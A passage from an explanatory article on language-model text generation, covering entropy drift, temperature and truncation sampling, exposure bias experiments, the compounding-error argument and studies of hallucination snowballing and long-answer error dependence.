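| 0.5 | 0.594 | 1.019 |

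Lowering the temperature reduces entropy and raises log loss. A mild reduction lowers entropy by 0.080 and raises log loss by only 0.009, but log loss rises quickly with further reductions. The temperatures fitted to human text are near 1, which suggests that real models would also predict worse after any substantial change in temperature.

Cao and colleagues measure diversity by log loss on human text, because it penalizes a model for missing anything people write. Top-k and top-p sampling drop tokens, so their log loss is infinite whenever the human text contains a dropped token. In real models too, entropy fell and log loss rose as the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.8 in small steps. Entropy and log loss met at a similar temperature in small and large models, which may explain why people still truncate about as much when sampling from large models as from small ones.

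Like a lower temperature, instruction tuning reduced entropy and raised log loss on human text, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. The Llama 3 family was an exception, since tuning seemed to increase its calibration error, but Cao and colleagues suspect this is due to a fault in how they processed its tokens. The general result helps explain why base models drift while chat assistants, which have both instruction tuning and truncation, can write long, coherent answers. The loss of diversity matters when someone wants many different attempts at a hard problem, or varied synthetic text for training another model.

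Too much truncation reverses the drift. In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) generated 900-token texts with the smallest GPT-2 model, ten for each setting, and tracked their average surprise. With a small k or p, surprise fell as the text went on and the model increasingly repeated itself, which they call the boredom trap. With a large k or p, surprise rose and the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap. By trial and error, they found settings in between at which surprise levelled off, as it did in the human text. One sample with p = 0.4 kept returning to the same sentence about a naval cipher. A sample from the same prompt with p = 1, which means no truncation, wandered from an open letter about extraterrestrials to a police investigation.

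Their own method, Mirostat, sets a target for the surprise and adjusts k after every token to stay near it. This keeps surprise steady at any length by design, so a flat curve is no evidence that the text is good. They therefore asked 43 people to rate 300-token texts. Of the four targets they tried, people liked 3 bits per token (about 2.1 nats) best, and more than half mistook such a text for a human one. In one of the paper's examples, however, the human continuation had a surprise of 5.3 bits under the same model. Readers may thus prefer text that is more predictable than what people write, at least from a weak model, so matching human entropy won't necessarily please them.

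More recent evidence on long texts comes from instruction-tuned models. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made ten of these models write fiction for 16,000 tokens by disabling the token that ends a text. Another language model scored each stretch of about 1,500 tokens from 1 to 10. At temperature 1, the scores fell from about 5 to about 2.5 under every truncation rule. Some of this decline must come from forcing stories to continue past their natural end, and a language model's scores are only a rough guide to quality.

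Roush and colleagues also counted how many candidate tokens each sampling rule kept. At temperature 2, top-p with p = 0.9 typically kept about 90,000 tokens, and its texts were incoherent from the first paragraph. A rule that keeps the same tokens at any temperature scored almost the same at 2 as at 1. Over 133 combinations of rule and temperature, the more tokens a setting kept, the worse the text was (a rank correlation of −0.77). So unlikely tokens ruin text when a rule keeps enough of them. But at temperature 1, top-p typically kept two tokens and several other rules only one, and the scores still halved, so rare tokens can hardly be the main cause of that decline.

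### Can a model lose entropy without losing accuracy?

Truncation works on one token at a time and ignores where each token leads. Braverman and colleagues showed that adjusting whole texts instead avoids the cost in log loss. Their correction raises the model's probability for each complete text to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$q_\lambda(x) = \frac{q(x)^{1+\lambda}}{Z_\lambda}$$

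The chosen λ gives the lowest log loss on human text. At that λ the slope of the loss is zero, which happens exactly when the adjusted model's entropy equals its log loss. The loss can't be higher than before, because λ = 0 gives back the original model.

An invented example shows how this correction differs from lowering the temperature. A model gives a probability of 0.5 each to two openings, A and B. Opening A has one possible continuation and opening B has ten equally likely ones, so there is one text with probability 0.5 and ten with 0.05 each. Squaring these (λ = 1) and rescaling gives A 91% and all the B texts together 9%, which moves probability away from the opening with the more uncertain continuation. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 at each token changes nothing, because the model's options are equally likely at every step.

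Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over all possible texts, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of length 1,000. Braverman and colleagues therefore also tried a version that looks one step ahead and reweights each candidate token by the entropy of the prediction that would follow it. On the Penn Treebank model, this lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points, a little over half of the gap in the table above.

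Cao and colleagues look ahead to the end of the text. Their rule gives the candidate token v after the prefix s a probability proportional to

$$\exp\bigl\{(1+\lambda_t)\log q(v \mid s) - \lambda_t\, H(\text{rest of the text} \mid s, v)\bigr\}$$

where H is the total entropy of everything the adjusted model would write after v. In the example, H is zero after A and 2.30 after B (the natural logarithm of 10), and with λ = 1 the rule again gives 91% and 9%. In general it only approximates the whole-text correction. Since H depends on how the adjusted model will behave later, the procedure starts at the last position and works backwards. At each position it first chooses λ to minimize the log loss, then trains a predictor to estimate the entropy that remains from there on. Cao and colleagues prove that if these predictors are accurate, the resulting model is almost entropy-calibrated and its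 log loss is no higher than the original model's.

The proof shows that the trade-off between stability and diversity isn't inevitable, but the procedure is unusable as it stands. It needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, which means 50 million predictors for 1,000 positions and 50,000 tokens. Each one learns from continuations that the model must first generate. Nobody has yet tested how accurately a network can predict future entropy.

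Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, offer a version called EPIC that needs less computation. It looks only a fixed number of tokens ahead and uses a single λ. To avoid computing the entropy for the whole vocabulary, it adds random noise to the logits so that picking the highest total is the same as sampling. It then uses upper and lower bounds on the entropy to rule out candidates that can't win, leaving only a handful to examine. Ahmed and Singh report that language models acting as judges preferred its stories and summaries to those from top-k, top-p and min-p sampling, and that it did better on mathematical problems. Their guarantee is weaker than Cao and colleagues', however, because it ensures the right average entropy a few tokens ahead only after human prefixes, not after prefixes the model wrote.

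## How much harm comes from a model reading its own output?

Base models predict human text well but drift when they write, and the most obvious possible cause is that the prefix then contains their own output. This concern predates large language models. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues argued that errors can accumulate quickly once a recurrent network, the kind of model then used for translation and image captioning, reads its own tokens instead of the true ones. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch between training and generation "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015).

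The idea that exposure bias explains drift needs evidence that a model does worse after its own text than after human text, and separate evidence that the difference grows as the text gets longer. If a model lost a little quality in its first sentence and no more after that, exposure bias would be real but would not explain drift.

### Training a model on its own mistakes

Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling as a remedy, which mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. As *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes it, the procedure draws a token from the model's prediction at each position and adds it to the prefix with probability p. Otherwise it adds the human token. The loss is still the negative log probability of the human token, but now given the mixed prefix. The probability p rises during training, so training starts with plain teacher forcing and ends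 with prefixes made mostly of the model's own tokens. Bengio and colleagues reported significant improvements on several tasks and used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 image captioning challenge.

Scheduled sampling is flawed because it changes the prefix but keeps the original target. Suppose people write only two texts, heads-heads and tails-tails, equally often, and the method uses the model's own token half the time (p = 0.5). When the training text is heads-heads, the model's token puts tails in the prefix a quarter of the time, and the loss then rewards predicting heads after tails. Over the whole training set, tails follows tails only 75% of the time. The model with the lowest loss therefore mixes heads and tails in a quarter of its texts, whereas under teacher forcing it would never mix them, just as people never do. *Professor Forcing* (2016) calls scheduled sampling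 "not a consistent estimation strategy", meaning that even unlimited data need not lead it to the true distribution, and credits Ferenc Huszár with the detailed argument. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) also objects that the training signal cannot distinguish an isolated mistake from one that causes further errors.

Ranzato and colleagues' MIXER instead lets the model write a complete output and then rewards it. The reward can be any score, such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a human reference. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), MIXER combines this reward with the ordinary log loss. Adversarial methods, such as SeqGAN and Professor Forcing, train a second network, the discriminator, to tell two kinds of sequences apart, and use its output to train the generator.

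### Why teacher forcing stayed

None of these methods displaced teacher forcing. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cites several comparisons in which adversarially trained text generators did no better than ordinarily trained ones, or did worse. One comparison varied the softmax temperature to evaluate models over the whole range of trade-offs between quality and diversity. This is a fair test because a generator that writes cleaner but less varied text may be no better than an ordinary model sampled at a lower temperature.

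Training methods also differ in how much computation they need. With teacher forcing, every prefix in a training text is known in advance, so a transformer can learn from all positions at once. Scheduled sampling has to produce tokens one after another, and adversarial methods need a second network.

He and colleagues also object to the word "bias", because a model that reached the true minimum of the log loss would write exactly as people do, so it would have no exposure bias. This is correct, but real models only come near that minimum.

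Researchers still invoke exposure bias in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) say in *DISTILLLENS* that students trained on fixed texts suffer from it because they never see their own mistakes in training, and that training on the student's own output reduces the mismatch but is slow. This remedy is sounder here than in scheduled sampling because the teacher can make a new prediction for whatever prefix the student wrote, so the target changes with the prefix.

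### Calibration on a translator's own output

Translation offers a direct test of calibration in free generation, because a human reference exists for every sentence. In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Wang, Tu and colleagues trained transformers on three language pairs. For English to German, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.39 percentage points when the model read human prefixes and 15.83 when it read its own. The models were mostly overconfident, but often underconfident on low-confidence tokens.

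However, the two figures also differ in how they define a correct token. After a human prefix, a token is correct if it matches the next word of the reference. After the model's own prefix there is no next word to match, so Wang and colleagues aligned the whole output with the reference by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. They counted tokens that the alignment left unchanged as correct and tokens that it replaced or deleted as errors.

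With a single reference, this labelling can make a perfect model look overconfident. Suppose translators write "despite" for some German word half the time and "in spite of" the other half, and the model gives exactly these probabilities. Once it has written "in", it correctly gives "spite" and then "of" a probability of 1. But half the time the reference has "despite", and the alignment marks "spite" and "of" as errors. Confidence on these tokens is 100%, but measured accuracy is 50%. This cannot happen on human prefixes, because the prefix already contains the translator's "in" when the model predicts "spite". Some of the 15.83 must come from this effect, but measuring how much would require several references per sentence.

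Training choices changed the gap considerably. In further English–German runs with beam search, a model trained without dropout or label smoothing, the two usual protections against overfitting, had a calibration error of 25.5 on its own output. With both, the error was 14.3. Dropout randomly disables parts of the network during training, and label smoothing trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the correct one. Wang and colleagues then smoothed confident predictions more strongly than less confident ones, which cut the error to 5.1 and barely changed BLEU (27.65 to 27.76). The share of underestimated tokens rose from 14% to 32%, so part of the gain may come from making the model less confident. If a perfect model would look overconfident under this measure, a lower error doesn't always mean that the model's probabilities are closer to the true ones.

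In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues divided each translation into a left, middle and right third, and found that overconfidence was equally common in all three. If exposure bias built up with every token, overconfidence should have been most common in the right third. But translated sentences are short, so this is weak evidence about long texts.

*Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Kumar and Sarawagi, 2019) reports calibration errors between 2.9 and 9.8 points for six published translation models tested on human prefixes. In an English–Vietnamese model, the most confident predictions had an average confidence of 0.98 but were right 82% of the time. Calibration was worst for the token that ends a sentence. In one English–German model, only 60% of end-of-sentence predictions with a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95 were correct. Calibration was also generally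 worse when the model's attention was spread over many source words, which suggests that uncertainty about what to translate next did not reach the output probabilities. Wang and colleagues cite this work as consistent with their own low figure on human prefixes, but Kumar and Sarawagi describe all six models as miscalibrated. Exposure bias therefore does not account for all the error in a translation model's free output, since some of it is present under teacher forcing.

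### Swapping the prefix

The most direct way to isolate the effect is to give the same model two kinds of prefix and compare what it writes next. He et al. did this with a 16-layer transformer trained on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. Each test began with 20 words from a real article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 words taken from the article or generated by the model. The model then wrote 20 more words, sampled at temperature 1. The main tests did not use top-k sampling because it produces cleaner prefixes, which could hide the problem.

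They scored the 20 new words with BLEU and several other measures of quality and diversity, then divided the score after human prefixes by the score after the model's own. A ratio of 1 means the model scored the same after both kinds of prefix. For comparison, they also fed the model human prefixes with the words shuffled.

A second test compared probabilities for the next word. This requires knowing the true distribution, so He and colleagues used a trained model as the source of "human" text and trained a smaller model on its samples. They measured the distance between the two models' predictions, first after prefixes the smaller model had generated and then after prefixes from the larger one, and divided the first distance by the second.

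| Measure | Prefix compared with a human one | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU of the continuation | Model's own | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| BLEU of the continuation | Shuffled human text | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 |
| Distance from the true next-word distribution | Model's own | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| Distance from the true next-word distribution | Shuffled human text | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 |

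Reading its own prefixes worsened the model's results by about 1% or less on nearly all measures, and the harm did not grow with prefix length. One diversity score rose from 1.002 to 1.008, which is too small a change to call a trend. Prefixes of 80 and 100 words gave similar results. Shuffling the prefixes did far more damage, so the tests could detect a bad prefix.

Human raters also saw little difference. In a study by He and colleagues, 130 crowd workers rated continuations from 0 to 5. At 60 words, average quality was 3.61 after human prefixes and 3.59 after the model's own. For consistency with the preceding text, the averages were 3.93 and 3.80, a gap of about 3%. Some of that gap probably comes from the prefix rather than the continuation, since it is hard to be consistent with a muddled text.

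The model also recovered from corrupted prefixes, an ability that He and colleagues call self-recovery. When it continued from a shuffled prefix, the quality of its text returned towards normal as it got further from the shuffled words. In one sample, after 120 scrambled words from an article about an Australian air force officer, the model immediately wrote a grammatical sentence about a wing commander who replaced him in October 1942. After a prefix of random words, it wrote about a party vice president who had died of "mild cancer of the left foot". These tests show recovery in the form of the text but don't check whether any of it is true.

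He and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect little harm from a model reading its own output. Suppose a language has only two-letter texts, and AA, AB, BA and BB are equally common. A model starts with A 90% of the time, predicts the second letter perfectly after B, and is off by 0.4 after A. Human texts start with A half the time, so the model's average error is 0.2 after human prefixes and 0.36 after its own, which is 1.8 times as much. But a model learns to predict well after B by seeing many texts that start with B, and those texts should also teach it to start with B more often. Training on log loss should thus steer a model towards prefixes after which it predicts well. The argument is good for common prefixes but weaker for the enormous number of rare ones that appear in the training data once or never.

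A small ratio can also make a weak model look good. In the second test the smaller model had a perplexity of 84 on Wikipedia, against 24 for the model it was imitating, so its predictions were already poor after true prefixes and there was less room for its own prefixes to make them worse. He and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, a model that ignores the prefix would pass their tests easily. They also found that ScratchGAN, an adversarially trained generator, did slightly better after its own prefixes than after true ones, though its creators admit that it writes worse text than a model trained in the ordinary way.

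### Excess error over longer texts

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite verdict with longer texts. They start from the imitation-learning bounds, which say that the total error over a text of length l lies between l and l² times the error per step. Let ε be the average KL divergence per token between human and model predictions after human prefixes, and R the total divergence over the text after the model's own prefixes. The excess accumulated error is

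$$\text{excess}(l) = \frac{R_{\le l} - l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}}{l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}} \times 100\%$$

If the model predicts as well after its own text as after human text, R equals lε and the excess is zero. If the excess is 50%, the model's total error is 1.5 times the total expected from teacher forcing.

The formula again requires the true distribution, so Arora and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2 model against a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, which stood in for human writers. They took 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and let the model continue each one up to a length of 512 tokens under several sampling rules. The last column gives the share of four-word sequences that repeat, which is 0.03 in human text.

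| Rule | Excess error | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 0.17 |
| Temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% | 0.22 |
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |

For greedy choice, Arora and colleagues give 61% in one place and over 70% in another. They describe the growth of the total error as near-quadratic, but their numbers suggest much slower growth. With fully quadratic growth, the excess after some 460 generated tokens would be around 46,000%, and at temperature 1 they measured 39%. If the excess grows in a straight line, as their plot roughly shows, the model's error per token at the end of the text is about 1.8 times its error after human prefixes. So errors do build up, but the total stays much closer to the best case than to the worst.

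Even this figure is uncertain because the fine-tuned copy is only a stand-in for human writers. GPT-2 was trained on many kinds of web pages, so its continuations may drift away from the style of Wikipedia. The copy still predicts Wikipedia-style text, so the distance between the two models would grow even if the continuations were sensible. The copy may also have partly memorized the articles the prompts came from, since it was fine-tuned on them. That would raise the error after human prefixes and make the excess look smaller instead.

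Arora and colleagues also argue that exposure bias causes the bad text. The sampling rule doesn't affect ε, so in their view random sampling must produce better text because less error accumulates. But the bad text could easily be causing the accumulation instead. Greedy choice can fall into a loop for some other reason, and the measured error then rises because human writers never produce a prefix full of loops. Arora and colleagues also report that perplexity tracks the error per token almost exactly (a correlation of 0.9997) but the error over whole generated texts only loosely (0.40). The first correlation is close to true by definition. The second is more useful because it means that a good score on human text is a poor guide to how well a model will generate text.

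### Unfamiliar input

A model's own output does more harm when its input is unlike its training data. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models on medical texts and tested them on medical, legal and IT texts, film subtitles and the Koran. Native speakers of German counted hallucinations, meaning translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Hallucinations made up 1–2% of translations on medical text and 33–35% on the other subjects. One model produced "Do not drive or use machines" for a verse of the Koran that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth.

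To see why, they compared the probability that the model gave to each word of the correct translation with the probability it gave to each word of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar subjects, the correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few positions. After that, the model gave the words of both sentences about the same probability. Once the model has written "Do not drive", the rest of the warning is likely given those words, and the German sentence has little effect. On medical text, the correct opening was so much more probable that a hallucination rarely started.

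Wang and Sennrich then continued the training with a method that avoids teacher forcing. The model samples four translations of each sentence, and training shifts probability towards those with a higher BLEU score. Hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in another. Translation quality improved slightly on these subjects and not at all on medical text. Exposure bias therefore seems to cause some of the hallucinations, but the model still hallucinated in more than a quarter of its translations on unfamiliar subjects. The new training also rewards BLEU directly, so it may have helped in ways unrelated to exposure bias.

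This partly explains why researchers disagreed for so long about whether exposure bias matters. Most tests used familiar material, where removing the bias brought no gain.

### A controlled test with known rules

Nobody knows the true distribution of natural text, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, used rock-paper-scissors. The models read 1,000 rounds between two players and had to work out each player's strategy and write the next 1,000 rounds. One player followed a fixed rule, such as copying the opponent's previous move, so the researchers could check every generated move against the rule, given the moves the model had already written. They also ran a teacher-forced version, in which the model predicted one move at a time from the true history.

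| Model | Correct next move, true history |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The two weaker models often failed even with a perfect history, so reading their own output cannot be their main problem. For the two stronger ones, the researchers attribute part of the remaining errors in free generation to the difficulty of following a rule over a long stretch. But the decline was mild. The stronger models lost some accuracy in the early rounds and then levelled off, and the weaker ones stayed mostly flat, which is close to what He and colleagues saw in ordinary text.

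These models are post-trained assistants, not base models, and the game is easy in one respect. A player who copies the last move needs to know only that move. The model has seen all three possible moves hundreds of times, so a mistake can never lead to an unfamiliar situation. When the rules depended on the last two rounds, the best model followed them less strictly. In a related task with sequences made from three letters, most models did much worse once the next letter depended on the previous eight, even when the prompt stated the rule. A simple program that counted what had followed each combination in the prefix still did well, so the prefix contained the information needed to predict the next letter.

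In the same study, 42% of the 282 strategies that the models identified incorrectly had move frequencies within 0.02 of the correct frequencies. Like the coin model, these strategies get the overall proportions nearly right but the dependence on history wrong.

### How small prefix effects and rising entropy fit together

He et al. found almost no harm from a model reading its own output, while the entropy measurements in the previous section show a gap that keeps widening. Both findings can be right, since much of the disagreement comes from the difference in text length.

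| Experiment | Model | Length of the model's own text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, BLEU | Transformer trained on Wikipedia | 20–60 words | 1% or less |
| He and colleagues, human ratings of consistency | Transformer trained on Wikipedia | 20–60 words | About 3% |
| Arora and colleagues, excess error at temperature 1 | Smallest GPT-2 | Up to about 460 tokens | 39% |
| Cao and colleagues, entropy | Nineteen base models | Up to 1,024 tokens | Gap that widens throughout |

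In the simple model of drift, each token has a 0.0005 probability of derailing the text for good, so only 3% of texts have derailed by token 60. If a derailed text loses about as much BLEU as one that follows a shuffled prefix, about 10%, the average loss is 0.3%, no bigger than the random variation between He and colleagues' runs. An experiment at 60 words could hardly have detected drift this slow, even though 39% of texts have derailed by token 1,000 and the average entropy is 1.2 nats too high. Arora and colleagues' figure is also compatible with this model, since an excess that rises in a straight line to 39% would be only about 5% at token 60.

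BLEU and entropy also measure different things. BLEU is higher when a continuation contains phrases that occur in human text, even if it wanders between subjects. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, which is high after an incoherent prefix because almost any subject could follow. In the simple model, the average loss of BLEU would be only about 4% even at token 1,000. Self-recovery after a shuffled prefix therefore doesn't refute the assumption that derailed texts stay derailed, because a text can become grammatical again without returning to its subject.

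The kind of model may matter as well. The transformer in He et al. was trained only on Wikipedia, so it could only return to encyclopedia text, whatever happened to its prefix. A base model trained on the whole web can drift into many more kinds of text, and the incoherent samples from Qwen2.5 included fragments of web code. This explanation is a guess. None of these experiments replaced a base model's own prefix with a human one at the lengths where entropy drifts. Doing so at 1,000 tokens with a current base model, and measuring both entropy and quality, would show how much of the drift comes from the prefix.

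## Does one mistake lead to more mistakes later in a long answer?

A text can stay fluent and on topic while its facts, reasoning steps or calculations go wrong, so the prefix experiments provide little evidence about whether errors in content lead to more errors. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made the best-known argument that they must, under the slogan "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model writes each token based on the tokens before it, as all the models discussed so far do.

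### The exponential-decay argument

Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, which is how PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes the quantity on LeCun's slides. An answer of n tokens is correct only if no token does this, so

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With a per-token error rate e of 0.001, the probability that a 1,000-token answer contains no errors is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. At 5,000 tokens it is 0.7%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this probability halves every 0.69/e tokens or so, which is about 700 tokens at an error rate of 0.1% and 70 tokens at 1%. Better training can lower e but never to zero, so on this argument every model fails if the answer is long enough.

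The blundering model from the section on whole texts follows the same formula. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but Miranda lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that compounding shows only how a model can fail to carry out a plan while it writes. That would make compounding a weakness of writing from left to right, whatever objective the model was trained on.

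### What happens without independence

Suppose a model averages one error per 1,000 tokens, and each answer has 1,000 tokens. If the errors are independent, 37% of the answers contain none. Now suppose the errors come in groups of ten, so that one answer in ten contains ten errors and the others contain none. The average error rate is the same, but 90% of the answers are fully correct.

So if one mistake does lead to others, the formula underestimates the share of flawless answers for the same overall error rate. The answers that do go wrong contain many errors instead of one.

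### What happens with recovery

To see what recovery changes, suppose that the text is always in one of two states, good or bad. At each token, a good text turns bad with probability 0.001 and a bad one turns good again with probability 0.05. In the long run the two flows balance, which gives the share of tokens in the bad state:

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.05} \approx 0.02$$

| Token | Chance of being in the bad state, no recovery | Chance of being in the bad state, with recovery |
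|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 2.0% |

With recovery, a bad spell lasts 20 tokens on average. Over 1,000 tokens, the model spends about 19 tokens in the bad state with recovery and about 368 without. But the probability of never making an error is 37% in both cases, so the value of recovery depends on what the reader needs. In a travel guide, a wrong opening time in one sentence does little harm if the next sentences are right. In a long calculation, one wrong number makes the result wrong even if the later arithmetic is correct, unless the model goes back and corrects the number.

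Models can correct their own mistakes. A participant in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* noted that a model writing out its reasoning may state a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer. The probability of error then rises and falls again, which the formula doesn't allow. Another participant replied that long outputs still move away from the training data, but as with the tilted coin, that alone doesn't make them bad.

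One guess in the same discussion is that models recover best from the kinds of mistakes that are followed by correct text in their training data. The web is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so a model can learn to carry on past them. Scientific papers contain few wrong steps followed by a correction, because researchers remove their mistakes before publishing, so a base model trained on finished papers would see little evidence that a wrong step is ever withdrawn. The guess fits the recovery of grammar after shuffled prefixes, but nobody in the discussion tested it on facts.

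Miranda proposes to test the formula directly by fitting both it and the two-state model to success rates at different lengths. The tests would use systems that pair a language model with a verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a formal proof and lets the language model try again when a step fails. There are no results yet.

### Do only a few tokens matter?

The third assumption, a constant error rate, is the target of Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They divide an answer's n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest, which grammar and the preceding text largely determine:

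$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They argue that the error rate of ordinary tokens approaches zero as the text provides more context, so that reliability depends only on k, the number of key tokens. The effect of length then depends on how k grows. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with an error rate of 1%, and the other tokens are always right. The answer is then correct 40% of the time. At 10,000 tokens, this falls to 0.01% if k grows in proportion to length, and to 6% if k grows with the square root of length. If k stays at 90, because all the key tokens come in the first 1,000, it remains 40%.

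Arbuzov and colleagues assume that k grows more slowly than n, but the measurement they rely on doesn't show this. In that measurement, about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If that share is stable, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is again exponential, but slower.

Arbuzov and colleagues' other main evidence is majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points, which they consider incompatible with errors that compound uniformly. But if 37% of the attempts are correct and the wrong ones scatter over many different answers, the most common answer is still the right one. Voting can therefore help even if the formula is true. They describe their model as a synthesis and say that nobody has measured its three quantities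 together on one benchmark.

They also describe how, after a mistake on a key token, later tokens stay consistent with that mistake, producing text that is fluent but wrong. A 2023 experiment tested this pattern.

### Defending a wrong first answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 questions that invite a yes or no before any explanation. The first set was about whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The second was about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The third gave a list of twelve flights and was about whether a route connected two cities. The correct answer was always yes in the first set and always no in the other two.

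The models began their answers with yes or no more than 95% of the time. A transformer can't solve such problems in a single step, so the first word was often a guess. When the guess was wrong, the explanation contained a false claim, such as GPT-4's statement that 9677 equals 13 × 745. The researchers then asked the same model about each claim in a new conversation, where GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 divides 9677.

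| Questions | Wrong answers, ChatGPT | Wrong answers, GPT-4 | Own false claims rejected, ChatGPT | Own false claims rejected, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 74.8% | 36.9% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 87.0% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 88.4% | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 83.4% | 67.4% | 87.0% |

(The 68.6% is probably a misprint, because the paper's own count of 98 out of 153 gives 64%.) Zhang and colleagues use the term "hallucination snowballing" for when a model commits to an early mistake and then makes more that it otherwise wouldn't.

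Next-token prediction suggests why one mistake can lead to more. People who write that a number isn't prime often go on to name its factors, so once the prefix contains a "No" to the question of whether a number is prime, a model that predicts human text well should give a factorization a high probability, whether or not one exists. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar account, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the prefix strengthens the association with the wrong continuation. The factorization's high probability is conditional on the wrong answer, so it isn't evidence that the factorization is correct.

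The rejection rates probably overstate what the models knew. Every claim they were asked to check was false, so a model that always said no would have scored 100%. The questions also guaranteed the second mistake, since no true factorization can support the claim that a prime number isn't prime. The study therefore shows that these models defended a wrong answer, but not how often an ordinary mistake in a long text leads to others.

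Both models are post-trained, and both are now old. Even with these models, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt removed most of the problem. Average error rates fell to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4, because the models no longer had to answer first. In the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, it rejected 95% of its own false claims when asked about them separately. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 had little effect.

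### Corrupting a model's earlier answer on purpose

To measure how mistakes spread, researchers need long answers in which every part is clearly right or wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces the SALT benchmark for this purpose. A program generates the problems, and each has exactly one correct long answer, so no person or model has to judge the responses. The main results cover six tasks with 1,748 problems and about 55,000 small units, such as single numbers in a matrix.

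| Task | What the model must write |
|---|---|
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from the given formulas |
| Matrix multiplication | All entries of the product |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix multiplied by every entry of another |
| DNA translation | The partner of each letter in a sequence (A with T, C with G) |
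| Words collection | All words of one kind in a passage, in order |

Amit and colleagues tested 55 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no base models. Forty were tuned to follow instructions, and 15 were trained to reason at length before answering. The tasks look easy but were hard at this length. On DNA translation, the models got an average of 37.8% of the letters right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

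Models were more accurate early in an answer than later, and their accuracy depended heavily on whether the earlier units were correct. When everything so far was correct, the next unit usually was too. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next one was correct only about half the time. If errors were independent, earlier mistakes would not affect later accuracy. The dependence was weaker in the code task and stronger for Kronecker products, and reasoning models were no more resilient than the others.

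This pattern doesn't prove that the early mistakes caused the later ones, because a hard problem produces mistakes throughout. The scoring also exaggerates the pattern. Amit and colleagues compare the answer with the solution position by position, so if a model skips one letter of DNA and translates the rest perfectly, about three quarters of the later letters count as wrong. They tried aligning the two sequences first, which changed the results on some tasks.

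They therefore intervened in the DNA task. They kept the question fixed and took the model's answer up to some letter. They replaced some correct letters with random wrong ones, or some wrong letters with the right ones, and had the model write the next letter again. They compared each result with that of the same model at the same position in the same sequence without the changes. They did this about 46,000 times and used a regression to separate the effects of changes to the whole prefix from those of changes to its last ten letters.

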